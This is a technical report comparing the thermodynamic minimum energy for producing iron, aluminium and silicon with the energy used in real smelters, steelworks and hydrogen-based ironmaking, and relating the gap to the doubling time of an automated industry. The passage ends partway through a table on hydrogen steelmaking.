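# Minimum energy for making iron, aluminium and silicon, compared with actual plants, and what the gap means for how fast automated industry could double

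## How a minimum energy is calculated and compared with a plant

Iron, aluminium and silicon occur in the Earth's crust mostly combined with oxygen. The main iron ores are iron oxides, bauxite yields alumina (aluminium oxide), and quartz is silicon dioxide. To get the element, a plant has to remove the oxygen, a step called reduction. This takes several times more energy per kilogram for aluminium and silicon than for iron.

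If machines did all the work in mines, smelters and factories, a shortage of labour would no longer hold industry back, but industry would still need energy to build more smelters, factories and power stations. If energy were the only limit, how much better ways of making metals and silicon could speed up growth would depend on how far today's processes are above the least energy that thermodynamics allows, and on how much closing part of that gap would help. Calculating the minimum takes a few lines of arithmetic. Comparing it with a real plant is harder, because the same smelter can appear to use less than twice its minimum or more than four times, depending on what the analyst counts.

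### Work, heat and the Gibbs free energy

The enthalpy change of a reaction, written ΔH, is the total energy the reaction absorbs, work and heat together. The Gibbs free energy change, ΔG, is the part that has to arrive as work: electricity, say, or the chemical energy of something that will burn. The two differ by an entropy term:

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

Here T is the absolute temperature and ΔS is the change in entropy, loosely the increase in disorder. Splitting an oxide increases disorder because it turns a solid into a solid (or liquid) plus a gas. The entropies in eCampusOntario's *Appendix 5 Thermodynamic Data*, a table from an open textbook, give an increase of about 313 joules per kelvin for splitting one mole of alumina (102 grams), and the oxygen gas accounts for 308 of them. At 25 °C, or 298 kelvin, TΔS is 93 kilojoules. In principle the surroundings can supply this part of the energy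 as room-temperature heat, but the rest has to be supplied as work.

No process can make an element from its oxide with less work than ΔG, the Gibbs free energy of the reaction. An ideal metal–air battery that turns aluminium and oxygen back into alumina delivers exactly ΔG as electricity. If a smelter needed less than that, the battery could power it, and cycling the same aluminium between the two would yield surplus work drawn only from the heat of the room, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The energy floor is therefore ΔG at room temperature per kilogram of element, and the enthalpy requirement is ΔH per kilogram.

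Running a smelter hot does not reduce the total minimum work, though it can replace some of the electricity with heat, which is sometimes useful. ΔG falls as the temperature rises because the TΔS term grows. At 960 °C, roughly the temperature of an aluminium cell, the room-temperature values of ΔH and ΔS give a ΔG for alumina of about 1,289 kilojoules per mole, against 1,582 at 25 °C. (This is approximate because it ignores the melting of the metal and changes in heat capacity.) The reaction must also take in 386 kilojoules of heat at 960 °C. An ideal heat pump working from surroundings at 25 °C needs 0.76 kilojoules of work for each kilojoule it delivers at 960 °C, or 293 kilojoules in all. Adding that to the 1,289 gives 1,582 again.

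The exergy of an energy supply is the most work it can do. Electricity is all exergy, a kilojoule of heat at 960 °C has 0.76 kilojoules of exergy, and heat at room temperature has none. A plant's exergy efficiency is the exergy stored in its products divided by the exergy supplied, so a plant at 100 per cent would use the minimum energy.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007) sets the minimum above ΔG. It starts from a free energy of 8.16 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, then adds 0.48 for the TΔS heat, because the cell would otherwise cool as the reaction proceeded, and 0.39 because the metal leaves molten at 960 °C. The total is 9.03, or 9.30 if the oxygen leaves hot as well. These additions are fair for a hot cell, which can't draw heat from the cooler air outside. But they apply to one way of making aluminium rather than to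 the reaction itself, so this report keeps ΔG as the minimum.

On either definition, the minimum assumes a reaction that proceeds infinitely slowly. The U.S. Department of Energy compares it to a round of golf in 18 strokes, a score that nobody can beat or will reach in practice. The assumption about speed matters more here than in an ordinary efficiency study, because an industry needs a lot of metal per day from each piece of equipment to double quickly, and running a reaction faster uses more energy.

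### The three floors

The calculation starts from the standard free energy of formation, the free energy change when a compound forms from its elements at 25 °C and a pressure of one bar. Splitting the compound back into its elements has the same free energy change with the opposite sign. For hematite, the iron oxide Fe₂O₃, the U.S. Geological Survey's tables of mineral properties give a free energy of formation of −744.4 kilojoules per mole. One mole of hematite contains two moles of iron, or 0.1117 kilograms. Dividing 744.4 kilojoules by that mass gives 6.66 megajoules per kilogram of iron. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so the minimum energy for iron is 1.85 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

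The same steps give the minimum energy for aluminium from alumina (−1,582.3 kilojoules per mole, two aluminium atoms) and for silicon from quartz (−856.3 kilojoules per mole, one silicon atom). The last column uses the same division, but with enthalpies of formation.

| Element | Oxide | Energy floor, MJ/kg (kWh/kg) | Enthalpy requirement, MJ/kg (kWh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | Fe₂O₃ | 6.66 (1.85) | 7.40 (2.05) |
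| Aluminium | Al₂O₃ | 29.3 (8.14) | 31.1 (8.63) |
| Silicon | SiO₂ | 30.5 (8.47) | 32.4 (9.01) |

The minimum energy per kilogram is more than four times as high for aluminium and silicon as for iron. Freeing an aluminium atom takes 2.1 times as much work as freeing an iron atom, because its bonds are stronger. Aluminium atoms are also lighter, so a kilogram contains about twice as many of them. The factors for silicon are similar.

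The free energies of formation listed by eCampusOntario, −742.2 kilojoules for hematite and −856.67 for quartz, are within 0.3 and 0.05 per cent of the U.S. Geological Survey's values. The two tables give identical figures for alumina, but probably because both took them from the same compilation, so that match is weaker evidence than it appears. The U.S. Geological Survey's own stated uncertainties for the three oxides are all 0.2 per cent or less. The choice of starting mineral matters more. Magnetite, another common iron ore, carries less oxygen per iron atom than hematite, and its free energy of formation works out at 6.04 megajoules per kilogram of iron, 9 per cent lower. That difference is still small compared with the uncertainty about how much energy plants consume.

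### From a floor to a voltage

For electrolysis, which splits a compound with an electric current, the minimum energy can be expressed in electrical quantities that an engineer can measure. Each aluminium atom in alumina needs three electrons to become metal, as does each iron atom in hematite, and each silicon atom in quartz needs four. Faraday's law fixes the charge on a mole of electrons at 96,485 coulombs. Multiplying this by the number of electrons per atom and dividing by the element's molar mass gives the charge required per kilogram, which is about 1,440 ampere-hours for iron, 2,980 for aluminium and 3,820 for silicon. No design can lower these figures, because they depend only on how many atoms are in a kilogram and how many electrons each atom needs.

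Energy is charge times voltage, so the floor divided by the charge is the minimum voltage. It comes to 1.29 volts for iron, 2.73 for aluminium and 2.22 for silicon, for a cell at room temperature that gives off oxygen. The energy use of any real cell then follows from

kWh/kg = voltage × (ampere-hours per kilogram ÷ 1,000) ÷ current efficiency

Current efficiency is the share of the charge that yields metal. The rest is lost to side reactions, such as new metal dissolving and oxidising again. A real cell also needs more than the minimum voltage. Part of the excess is overpotential, the extra voltage needed to run the electrode reactions at a useful rate, and part drives the current through the resistance of the liquid, the electrodes and the connections.

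The U.S. Department of Energy gives 4.6 volts and a current efficiency of 95 per cent as typical for an aluminium cell. With these values, the formula yields 4.6 × 2.98 ÷ 0.95, or 14.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Raising the current efficiency to 100 per cent would save 5 per cent of that energy. The voltage is well above its minimum, so nearly all the possible savings in such a cell would come from lowering it.

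The U.S. Department of Energy gives the minimum voltage for an industrial cell as 1.2 volts, less than half of the 2.73 volts above. Both figures are correct, but 2.73 volts is the minimum at room temperature without a carbon anode (the positive electrode). Industrial cells use a carbon anode that burns away as the oxygen arrives, which lowers the room-temperature minimum to 1.71 volts. They also run at 960 °C, where heat supplies some of the energy, and this lowers the minimum to 1.2 volts. A cell running at 4.6 volts uses about 3.8 times the lower minimum but only 1.7 times the higher one, so the size of the gap depends on which minimum is used.

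### One smelter, many distances

The figure of 14.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram is a convenient test case because the U.S. Department of Energy uses it for a modern smelter and reports enough about the smelter's supplies to recalculate the energy use with several different boundaries.

Electricity causes the largest distortion. Delivered energy counts electricity at the plant's meter, while primary energy counts the fuel burned to generate it, so the primary figure depends on the power station. The U.S. Department of Energy compares two identical smelters. With hydroelectric power, the figure is 14.4 on both measures. With coal power, it is 14.4 at the meter and 36.0 in primary energy, though the Department's own conversion rate for coal, about three units of fuel per unit delivered, would put the primary figure nearer 44. Much of the literature on embodied energy, the total spent on a material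 from ore onwards, uses primary energy, which makes electrically produced materials look further from their minimum energy than they are. The convention is wrong for an industry that runs on its own solar panels, because no coal-fired station loses two-thirds of its fuel's energy in supplying it.

Ignoring carbon causes the opposite error. A carbon anode supplies chemical energy as it burns to carbon dioxide, which cuts the electrical work the reaction needs from 8.16 to 5.11 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. The difference of 3.05 equals the free energy of burning the third of a kilogram of carbon that the reaction consumes, so the total energy needed is unchanged. Comparing only the smelter's electricity with the full 8.16 minimum therefore makes the smelter look more efficient than it is. One way to correct this is to lower the minimum, as the U.S. Department of Energy does. Its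 figure for a carbon-anode cell is 5.99, including the heat in the hot metal. Another way is to keep the 8.16 minimum and add the carbon to the energy used. By the Department's figures, the coke and pitch in American anodes held about 5.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, which brings the smelter's total to 19.5. Both methods put the smelter at about 2.4 times its minimum.

Official studies differ in how they treat carbon. *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, a survey of American steelmaking by Jamison, Kramer and colleagues, counts only energy used on site and leaves out feedstock energy, meaning fossil fuel that a plant uses as a material. In ironmaking, coke is both a fuel and a reductant, the substance that takes the oxygen from the ore, so a plant's apparent efficiency can depend on whether statisticians class the coke as fuel or feedstock.

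Off-gas raises a similar problem at the other end of the process. In an ideal silicon furnace, carbon takes the oxygen out of quartz and leaves as carbon monoxide. Based on the U.S. Geological Survey's enthalpies, this furnace takes in 6.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 7.8 kilowatt-hours of carbon per kilogram of silicon, or 14.6 in total. The enthalpy requirement is only 9.0, and the other 5.6 leaves as carbon monoxide, which can still be burned. A plant that uses the heat from burning this gas and subtracts that energy from its input operates exactly at its enthalpy requirement, while one that flares the gas uses 1.6 times as much, even though the chemistry is the same and the furnace loses no heat.

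The comparison also depends on the starting material. The minimum for aluminium starts from pure alumina, which has to be refined from bauxite. In the U.S. Department of Energy's accounts for 2003, mining and refining the bauxite took a further 7.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, and making the anodes took 0.7, not counting the energy in their carbon. Starting instead from gibbsite, the hydrated aluminium oxide in much bauxite, raises the minimum by only 0.08 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or 1 per cent. Almost all the energy a refinery uses is therefore in excess of the minimum, and a comparison that starts at the smelter leaves it out.

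| What counts as the smelter's energy | Energy used, kWh/kg | Minimum, kWh/kg | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the meter, against the full floor | 14.4 | 8.14 | 1.8 |
| Electricity at the meter, against the carbon-anode minimum | 14.4 | 5.99 | 2.4 |
| Electricity and anode carbon | 19.5 | 8.14 | 2.4 |
| Electricity and carbon, plus mining, refining and anode-making | 27.8 | 8.23 | 3.4 |
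| Coal burned for the electricity, no anode carbon | 36.0 | 8.14 | 4.4 |

A percentage saving depends on what it is measured against. Jamison and colleagues estimate that the best technology available would save American steelmakers 240 trillion British thermal units a year. They call this a 39 per cent saving because they measure it against the gap between current use and the thermodynamic minimum. Measured against current use, which is 999 trillion, it is 24 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the cut in total energy use is 24 per cent.

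From here on, a plant's energy use means the energy delivered to it per kilogram of product, counting both the electricity at its meter and the chemical energy of the fuels and reductants it consumes. This is compared with the full minimum energy, whether or not the process uses carbon. Credits for off-gas and the energy for preparing the ore are listed separately. The measure counts a unit of energy in coal as equal to a unit of electricity, though a power station gets only about a third of a unit of electricity from that coal. This weakness seems tolerable for an industry that makes its electricity directly from sunlight. Hydrogen needs extra care because its energy of combustion is 286 kilojoules per mole as heat but only 237 as work, a difference of 17 per cent, whereas for carbon the two values are nearly equal.

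### Energy payback time and the simplest bound on growth

Savings per kilogram affect growth through the energy payback time, E: the time an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as its builders spent on it. Let K be the energy spent on all the power systems now standing. By the definition of E, they deliver K/E per unit of time. If every bit of that output goes into building more of the same, K grows at the rate K/E. That is exponential growth, and the doubling time is

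doubling time = ln 2 × E ≈ 0.69 × E

The result is a lower limit on the doubling time, because any energy that goes to another use slows the doubling. The systems double in less than one payback time because growth compounds. New capacity starts contributing as soon as it is built, before the old capacity has supplied the energy for a complete copy of itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how a more efficient smelter would affect the doubling time. Suppose a solar array takes 1,200 kilowatt-hours of delivered energy to make and yields 4 kilowatt-hours a day. Its energy payback time is 300 days, and an industry built on such arrays cannot double in less than 208 days. Suppose also that half of the 1,200 kilowatt-hours goes into producing metals and silicon, with processes that use twice their minimum energy. Reducing all of these processes to the minimum, which no engineer expects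 to do, would save 300 kilowatt-hours. The payback time would fall to 225 days and the minimum doubling time to 156 days. Halving the energy for materials therefore shortens the minimum doubling time by a quarter, because the energy for the rest of the array's production is unchanged.

Both sides of the ratio have to be measured as delivered energy. If the 1,200 kilowatt-hours were counted as coal burned in power stations, the figure could be as high as 3,600 and the payback time 900 days, for the same array and factories. The bound also leaves out the energy used to build the smelters and factories, and the delays in moving materials between them, both of which lengthen the doubling time in a fuller calculation. The U.S. Department of Energy likewise excludes the energy embodied in equipment and buildings from its accounts. This does no harm for a smelter that will run for decades, but an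 industry that doubles every few months has had very little time to spread that energy over its output.

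## Iron from the blast furnace

Most new iron comes from blast furnaces, tall shafts in which carbon removes the oxygen from the ore. A steelworks built around them has four main stages. Ovens bake coal into coke, a sinter plant fuses fine ore into lumps, the furnace turns the lumps into liquid iron with about 5 per cent carbon in it, and a converter burns out the carbon to leave steel. Rolling mills then shape the steel.

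In principle, nearly all the energy needed to make steel goes into reducing iron oxide to iron. De Beer, Worrell and Blok (1998), in *Future Technologies for Energy-Efficient Iron and Steel Making*, put the free energy needed to reduce hematite at 6.6 gigajoules per tonne of iron. This matches the earlier minimum of 6.66 megajoules per kilogram, since the two units are equal. Separating the oxide from the other minerals in the ore adds at most 0.08 gigajoules per tonne, and shaping the steel adds almost nothing. A good steelworks uses nearly three times the minimum, and most of the loss occurs outside the blast furnace.

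### From ore to liquid steel

Gas has to rise through the furnace while ore and fuel sink, so there must be gaps between the pieces, and the fuel must be strong enough to carry the weight above it. Coke is strong enough. Coke ovens make it by heating coal until the volatile matter leaves as gas and tar, and 1.3 tonnes of coal yield about a tonne of coke. Sintering fuses fine ore into lumps, because powder would block the gas.

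Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000), in *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, calculated how much energy these two steps need with no heat loss. Heating the coal to 1,100 °C takes 0.8 gigajoules per tonne of steel, and heating the ore to 1,350 °C takes 1.6. Plants in the 1990s used 2.2 to 2.6 to make coke, after subtracting the energy in the gas and by-products, and 2.1 to 2.4 to prepare the ore. The total of 4.3 to 5.0 is 65 to 75 per cent of the minimum energy for making iron, yet the reduction reaction needs neither step. In the plant that de Beer and colleagues analysed, the coke and sinter even cool to room temperature before they enter the furnace.

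The simplest description of the furnace has carbon taking all the oxygen and leaving as carbon dioxide:

2 Fe₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Fe + 3 CO₂

The reaction uses 161 kilograms of carbon per tonne of iron, and that carbon has a heating value of 5.3 gigajoules. The reaction cannot run by itself at room temperature, because splitting the oxide takes about 1.5 gigajoules more free energy than forming the carbon dioxide releases. Adding this to the carbon's heating value gives 6.8 gigajoules, which is within about 2 per cent of the floor, as expected.

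Real furnaces use carbon monoxide to remove oxygen from the ore. Air at about 1,100 °C enters near the bottom and burns coke to make the gas, which rises and turns hematite into magnetite, then wüstite (roughly FeO) and finally iron. In the hotter part of the shaft, the carbon dioxide from these reactions combines with more coke to form carbon monoxide again, a reaction that absorbs heat. The step from wüstite to iron reaches equilibrium while much of the gas is still carbon monoxide, so the furnace has to make far more of it than the ore can use. De Beer and colleagues put carbon use at 350 to 400 kilograms per tonne of iron, more than twice the ideal amount. About 50 kilograms dissolve in the iron, and much of the rest leaves the top of the furnace in a gas that can still burn.

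The dissolved carbon lowers the iron's melting point from 1,535 °C to about 1,150 °C, so the metal, known at this stage as hot metal or pig iron, runs easily out of the furnace. The carbon also fuels the converter, or basic oxygen furnace, where a jet of oxygen burns it, mostly to carbon monoxide. This releases more heat than the steel needs, so operators add cold scrap to absorb the surplus. In theory the converter needs no outside energy, but in practice it uses 0.2 to 0.4 gigajoules per tonne.

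### Why the usual minimum is higher than the floor

Fruehan and colleagues added up the heat needed to warm and melt the materials, drive the reactions and dissolve one substance in another, rather than calculating free energies. They left out heat lost through furnace walls and energy lost in machinery, and they subtracted all the energy in the off-gas from the furnace's energy use. They estimate an uncertainty of 1 to 3 per cent. They started with pure ore, then added real conditions one at a time.

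| Product and conditions | Energy, GJ per tonne of product |
|---|---|
| Liquid iron from pure hematite | 8.62 |
| Hot metal with 5 per cent carbon | 9.81 |
| The same, with 6 per cent impurities in the ore | 10.22 |
| The same, with some silicon and manganese in the metal | 10.27 |
| The same, with ash in the coke and coal | 10.42 |
| Reported use in plants of the 1990s | 13–14 |

The first case is almost 2 gigajoules above the floor. About 0.7 gigajoules of that is the TΔS heat, which Fruehan and colleagues count like any other energy. The other 1.27 gigajoules heats the iron to its melting point and melts it. The iron gives this heat back as it cools, so a plant could recover some of it, and a process that made solid iron at a low temperature would not need it.

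The minimum rises from 8.62 to 9.81 gigajoules mostly because hot metal contains carbon, which is itself a fuel. The 50 kilograms of carbon in a tonne of hot metal hold 1.6 gigajoules, which more than offsets the saving from having 5 per cent less iron to reduce. Impurities and ash add a further 0.6 gigajoules, largely because the furnace has to melt them, along with added lime, into slag.

That leaves a gap of 2.6 to 3.6 gigajoules between the last ideal case and the plants. Spilled and discarded metal accounts for a little of it, and heat for most of the rest. Plants typically lose 1 to 3 per cent of their hot metal during handling and treatment, and each per cent adds 0.1 gigajoules if nobody recovers the iron.

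The credit for off-gas matters more than any of these corrections, because even an ideal furnace takes in 15 to 16 gigajoules per tonne of hot metal and returns about 5.5 gigajoules as gas.

Fruehan and colleagues give a minimum of 7.9 gigajoules per tonne for liquid steel, against 10.5 to 11.5 in plants. The minimum is lower than the 8.6 for liquid iron from pure ore because some of the steel comes from scrap, and the calculation counts no energy for making the scrap. A tonne of hot metal can melt 290 kilograms of scrap in the converter and yields 1,240 kilograms of steel. Dividing 9.81 gigajoules by 1.24 tonnes gives 7.9 gigajoules per tonne.

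Making that scrap from ore originally took about 7.35 gigajoules per tonne on the same basis. Including this energy raises the figure for liquid steel to 9.6. Of that, 0.95 leaves the converter in unburnt carbon monoxide, and the remaining 8.7 agrees with the direct calculation for iron from ore at the same temperature. The higher figure is the better guide for an industry that doubles quickly, because most of its steel would be new and still in use, leaving little to scrap.

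### What plants use today

The industry usually quotes an energy use of 20.95 gigajoules per tonne of steel in 2024, down from about 50 in the 1960s. The figure comes from worldsteel, the steel producers' association, and needs some adjustment before it can be usefully compared with the theoretical minimum.

The headline figure averages different steelmaking routes. worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators report 2025* (2025) gives 23.88 for the blast furnace route, which uses about 10 per cent scrap. That is 14 per cent higher than the headline figure. Plants that reduce ore without melting it and then use an electric arc furnace are at 23.30, and arc furnaces that melt mainly scrap are at 9.84. Scrap-fed arc furnaces make 21 per cent of the world's steel, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*, and weighting the routes by that share reproduces the headline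 figure to within about 0.1.

The long-term trend has the same problem, since a growing share of scrap lowers the average even if no furnace improves. Most of the fall had happened by 2007, when the average was 20.10. It dipped to 19.53 in 2018 and had risen to 21.30 by 2023. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because worldsteel's *Sustainability indicators 2024 report* (2024) includes direct reduction only from 2021. Still, the last 17 years of the series show little sign of progress.

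Under worldsteel's *Climate action data collection*, a site reports everything under its control, including hot rolling, cold rolling and galvanising, and divides by its output of crude steel. Sites differ in how much finishing they do, which adds 5 to 20 per cent of noise to comparisons of their emissions. The reporting boundary excludes mining and transport, and worldsteel estimates that supplying raw materials takes about 10 per cent of the total energy for this route. The data cover roughly 200 sites, which produce about 22 per cent of world output. Companies supply the data voluntarily, and worldsteel cannot verify them independently.

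Electricity is the least certain part. The published definition of energy intensity gives no conversion factor, but the numbers for scrap-fed arc furnaces suggest that electricity is counted as primary energy. worldsteel says that electricity supplies 50 to 70 per cent of these furnaces' energy. If the 9.84 gigajoules were delivered energy, that would mean about 1,400 to 1,900 kilowatt-hours per tonne, but de Beer and colleagues report 350 for arc furnaces in 1990. Rolling and other equipment can't plausibly account for so large a difference. If each kilowatt-hour is counted as 10 megajoules of fuel, a rate that Fruehan and colleagues use for American power stations, the range falls to about 490 to 690, which is believable for a whole site.

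Electricity is only 10 to 15 per cent of the energy used in the blast furnace route, so the correction is small. Converting the electricity at the same rate lowers the total from 23.88 to about 22 gigajoules of delivered energy per tonne, or 6.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is 3.3 times the minimum. If the original figure already counts electricity at the meter, the ratio is 3.6. Allowing for scrap also raises the ratio, because only nine-tenths of the iron comes from ore, and 22 gigajoules is about 3.7 times the minimum for that part.

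### Where the energy goes

De Beer and colleagues analysed the detailed energy balance of a reference plant that the International Iron and Steel Institute had assembled from the most efficient commercial equipment of the early 1980s. The plant uses 18.0 gigajoules per tonne of rolled steel, which is very nearly delivered energy because it generates its own electricity from its own gases. This figure is not directly comparable with today's average, because scrap makes up 25 per cent of the plant's converter charge and the balance omits cold rolling and coating. But the equipment is similar enough to today's to show where the losses are.

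The balance is in exergy, so heat counts only for the work it could do. Each share is a fraction of the 22.6 gigajoules per tonne that enter the plant. Most of that is in coal, and 1.9 gigajoules per tonne is in scrap.

| Where the exergy goes | GJ per tonne of rolled steel | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the rolled steel | 6.6 | 29% |
| Tar, benzole, fine coke, exported gas and steam | 3.0 | 13% |
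| Steel offcuts for remelting, and slag | 1.3 | 6% |
| Lost in the coke ovens and sinter plant | 3.5 | 16% |
| Lost in the blast furnace and its air heaters | 2.8 | 12% |
| Lost in the converter | 0.5 | 2% |
| Lost in casting, reheating and hot rolling | 2.6 | 11% |
| Lost in the power plant and elsewhere | 2.2 | 10% |

The blast furnace and its air heaters cause only about a quarter of the plant's exergy losses. The coke ovens and sinter plant together lose more than that, and casting and rolling lose nearly as much as the furnace and heaters. The plant's exergy efficiency is 29 per cent, or 48 per cent if every by-product is used.

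Much of the loss comes from heating materials and then letting them cool. Radiation and convection account for 3.6 gigajoules per tonne, of which about 2.5 comes from hot material cooling down. Three-quarters of the cast steel slabs cool to room temperature and the rest to 500 °C, before a furnace reheats them all to 1,200 °C for rolling. According to Fruehan and colleagues, rolling a slab from 25 centimetres to 2 millimetres takes 0.025 gigajoules per tonne, while reheating a cold slab takes at least 0.825. Plants used 2.0 to 2.4 for hot rolling. Heat is also lost in the slag, which takes roughly 0.4 gigajoules per tonne of hot metal to heat and melt.

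Other losses would remain even with perfect insulation. Burning a fuel without preheating destroys about 30 per cent of its exergy, because the fuel could in principle do more work than the hot gases it turns into. De Beer and colleagues attribute losses of 2.0 to 2.5 gigajoules per tonne to combustion across the plant. Combustion is also why the power plant, which runs on surplus gas, loses 1.9 gigajoules, almost as much as the blast furnace. A full credit for off-gas is therefore generous, because the works can turn only part of the gas's energy into electricity.

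### What can still be saved

Good plants already recover most of the energy that is easy to recover. Gases from the coke ovens, blast furnace and converter typically meet more than 60 per cent of a works' energy needs, according to worldsteel, and operators flare them only when they have no other use. The 1980s reference plant had turbines driven by the pressure of the furnace gas, waste-heat boilers in the rolling mill and heat exchangers that warmed incoming air with exhaust. It did not recover heat from the slabs or from the coke, which it quenched with water. De Beer and colleagues found little research on recovering heat from hot solids.

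In their survey of the American steel industry, Jamison and colleagues also found that most of the savings available with existing technology lie outside the furnace. Hot rolling accounts for 35 per cent of the energy that the best existing technology could save, cold rolling for 20 per cent and converters for 13 per cent. Ironmaking is not among the four largest items. It is the largest, at 32 per cent, among the further savings from technology still under development. Those further savings would bring the industry's energy use to 39 per cent below its 2010 level, though Jamison and colleagues call such estimates speculative. The ranking probably understates ironmaking, because the survey leaves out fossil fuel used as feedstock. Its baseline is also a recession year, when half-idle plants ran inefficiently.

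A newer calculation supports the ranking. Na, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the theoretical energy for each step under ordinary and favourable conditions in *Theoretical Energy Consumption Analysis for Sustainable Practices in Iron and Steel Industry*. Favourable conditions reduce it from 0.76 to 0.07 gigajoules for hot rolling, but only from 8.81 to 8.38 gigajoules for ironmaking.

The most efficient works of the 1990s used 19 gigajoules of primary energy per tonne of steel, including hot rolling and with 10 per cent scrap. Judging by the reheating figures above, sending the slabs to the mill while they are still hot might save another 1 to 1.5 gigajoules. A rough estimate of the realistic minimum for a works with coke ovens and a sinter plant is therefore about 17 to 18 gigajoules per tonne, or 4.7 to 5.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is still 2.6 to 2.7 times the floor. This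 is 15 to 20 per cent less than today's 22 gigajoules, where the 15 per cent figure allows for the cold rolling that today's figure includes.

Using much less energy requires eliminating whole steps. Smelting reduction processes feed coal and usually fine ore straight into the reactor, without coke ovens or a sinter plant. De Beer and colleagues reviewed these processes and forecast in 1998 that smelting reduction, combined with casting steel close to its final thickness, would reduce primary energy to 12.5 gigajoules per tonne, and perhaps to 10 if someone learned to reuse the heat of the hot steel. Worldsteel's energy figures still have no separate category for smelting reduction. Even 12.5 gigajoules would be nearly twice the floor, because the process would still have to melt the iron and burn coal for heat.

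## Iron made with hydrogen or by electrolysis

A steelworks can make iron without coal by using hydrogen or an electric current to remove the oxygen from the ore. Engineers have developed both methods mainly to cut carbon dioxide emissions. They may not save energy, because electrolysers waste a good part of the electricity they use, and most of these processes make solid iron that a furnace then has to melt.

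### Reducing ore without melting it

Hydrogen reduction uses a shaft furnace. Ore pellets enter at the top and sink slowly while hot gas rises between them and removes their oxygen. The iron stays solid in the shaft furnace and leaves as porous pellets called sponge iron or direct reduced iron, which an electric arc furnace then melts into steel.

Shaft furnaces are an established technology, but most run on natural gas, which the plant first converts into a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. *The (New) Gold Standard for Ironmaking*, by Chevrier, describes the process of Midrex, the largest supplier of these plants. The gas entering the furnace is about 55 per cent hydrogen and 35 per cent carbon monoxide, so hydrogen already removes much of the oxygen from the ore. A plant uses 2.4 to 2.6 gigacalories of natural gas and about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of briquetted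 iron. That is 2.9 to 3.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about 1.6 times the minimum of 1.85, though the iron is still solid and contains the ore's impurities.

With pure hydrogen the overall reaction is

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

As in the blast furnace, the ore passes through magnetite and wüstite on the way to iron, and the step from wüstite to iron is the hardest. According to Chevrier, the gas in this step must contain more than two molecules of hydrogen for every molecule of water vapour, so at most a third of the hydrogen can react. Because this step removes two-thirds of the oxygen, about three molecules of hydrogen must pass over the ore for each atom of iron, although only one and a half react over all the steps.

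A blast furnace has the same problem with carbon monoxide, and its surplus leaves as off-gas. A hydrogen plant can recycle its surplus by cooling the gas from the top of the shaft, condensing out the water and returning the remaining hydrogen to the shaft. This takes some heat and pumping but loses very little hydrogen.

Heat is the harder problem because, at 800 °C, reducing wüstite with hydrogen absorbs 16.4 kilojoules per mole, while reducing it with carbon monoxide releases 17.6. The heat absorbed is enough to cool three moles of hydrogen by about 180 °C. There is little room for cooling in the furnace, because the reactions are too slow to be practical below about 600 °C and the pellets stick together above about 1,000 °C. *The use of green H2 and sustainable carburization to Fe3C* (van Leeuwen, 2024) gives hydrogen a reaction rate two to three times that of carbon monoxide, which is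 an advantage, but the plant still has to supply the missing heat by heating the gas more or circulating more of it.

### The electricity in the hydrogen

Three moles of hydrogen weigh 6.05 grams and yield 111.7 grams of iron, so a tonne of iron needs 54 kilograms of hydrogen. Splitting water takes at least 237 kilojoules of work per mole of hydrogen, or 32.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Making the hydrogen therefore takes at least 1.77 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of iron.

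This is 0.08 below the floor because, at room temperature, hydrogen can't quite remove the oxygen from hematite without extra energy. In a furnace, the heat of the gas supplies that energy.

An ordinary electrolyser can't get near 1.77 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of iron either. Splitting water absorbs a total of 286 kilojoules per mole, or 39.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. An ideal cell would run at 1.23 volts and draw part of that energy from its surroundings as heat. Industrial cells run above 1.48 volts, where electricity supplies all 286 kilojoules and any excess becomes heat that the operator has to remove. Their practical minimum is therefore 2.13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of iron.

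HYBRIT, a joint venture of the steelmaker SSAB, the iron ore miner LKAB and the power company Vattenfall, runs a pilot plant in Luleå in northern Sweden. Its commercial alkaline electrolysers have a capacity of 910 cubic metres of hydrogen an hour and need about 4.5 megawatts, or 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, according to HYBRIT's *Fossil-free steel production ready for industrialisation* (2024). This is a nominal rating rather than a measurement over months of operation, and is equivalent to running the cells at about 2.07 volts. At that rate, making the 54 kilograms of hydrogen needed per tonne of iron takes 3.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of iron, 1.7 times the minimum.

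Smaller or less steadily used equipment may use more electricity per kilogram of hydrogen. The two 700-kilowatt electrolysers at an Australian mine make about 530 kilograms of hydrogen a day, according to SMM's *FMG's smelter taps first hot metal*. If they ran at full power around the clock, they would use 63 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

### Adding up a whole plant

A plant also needs hydrogen or some other fuel for heat. *Green steel* (Rosner, Papadias and colleagues, 2023) models a plant with a hydrogen shaft furnace and an arc furnace that can make about 1.2 million tonnes of steel slabs a year. In the version that burns a little natural gas, the plant uses 67 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of steel. The gas flows in the model imply that 55 kilograms react with the ore. About 8 burn with injected oxygen to heat the gas, and the other 4 leave in a small bleed stream that keeps nitrogen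 from building up and is then burned as fuel. If hydrogen replaces the natural gas, the plant needs 76 kilograms per tonne.

The sponge iron leaves the shaft at 700 °C and goes into the arc furnace hot, which saves electricity. The furnace uses 360 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 34 kilograms of carbon per tonne. Some carbon is useful even in a plant without coal, because blowing it in with oxygen makes the slag foam, and the foam insulates the steel. HYBRIT uses carbon from biomass for this.

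The model treats hydrogen as a supplied input, so it excludes the energy used to make it. Combining the model's all-hydrogen version with the rating of HYBRIT's electrolysers gives the plant's full delivered energy.

| Where the energy goes | kWh per kg of steel | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Making the hydrogen that reacts with the ore | 3.03 | 60% |
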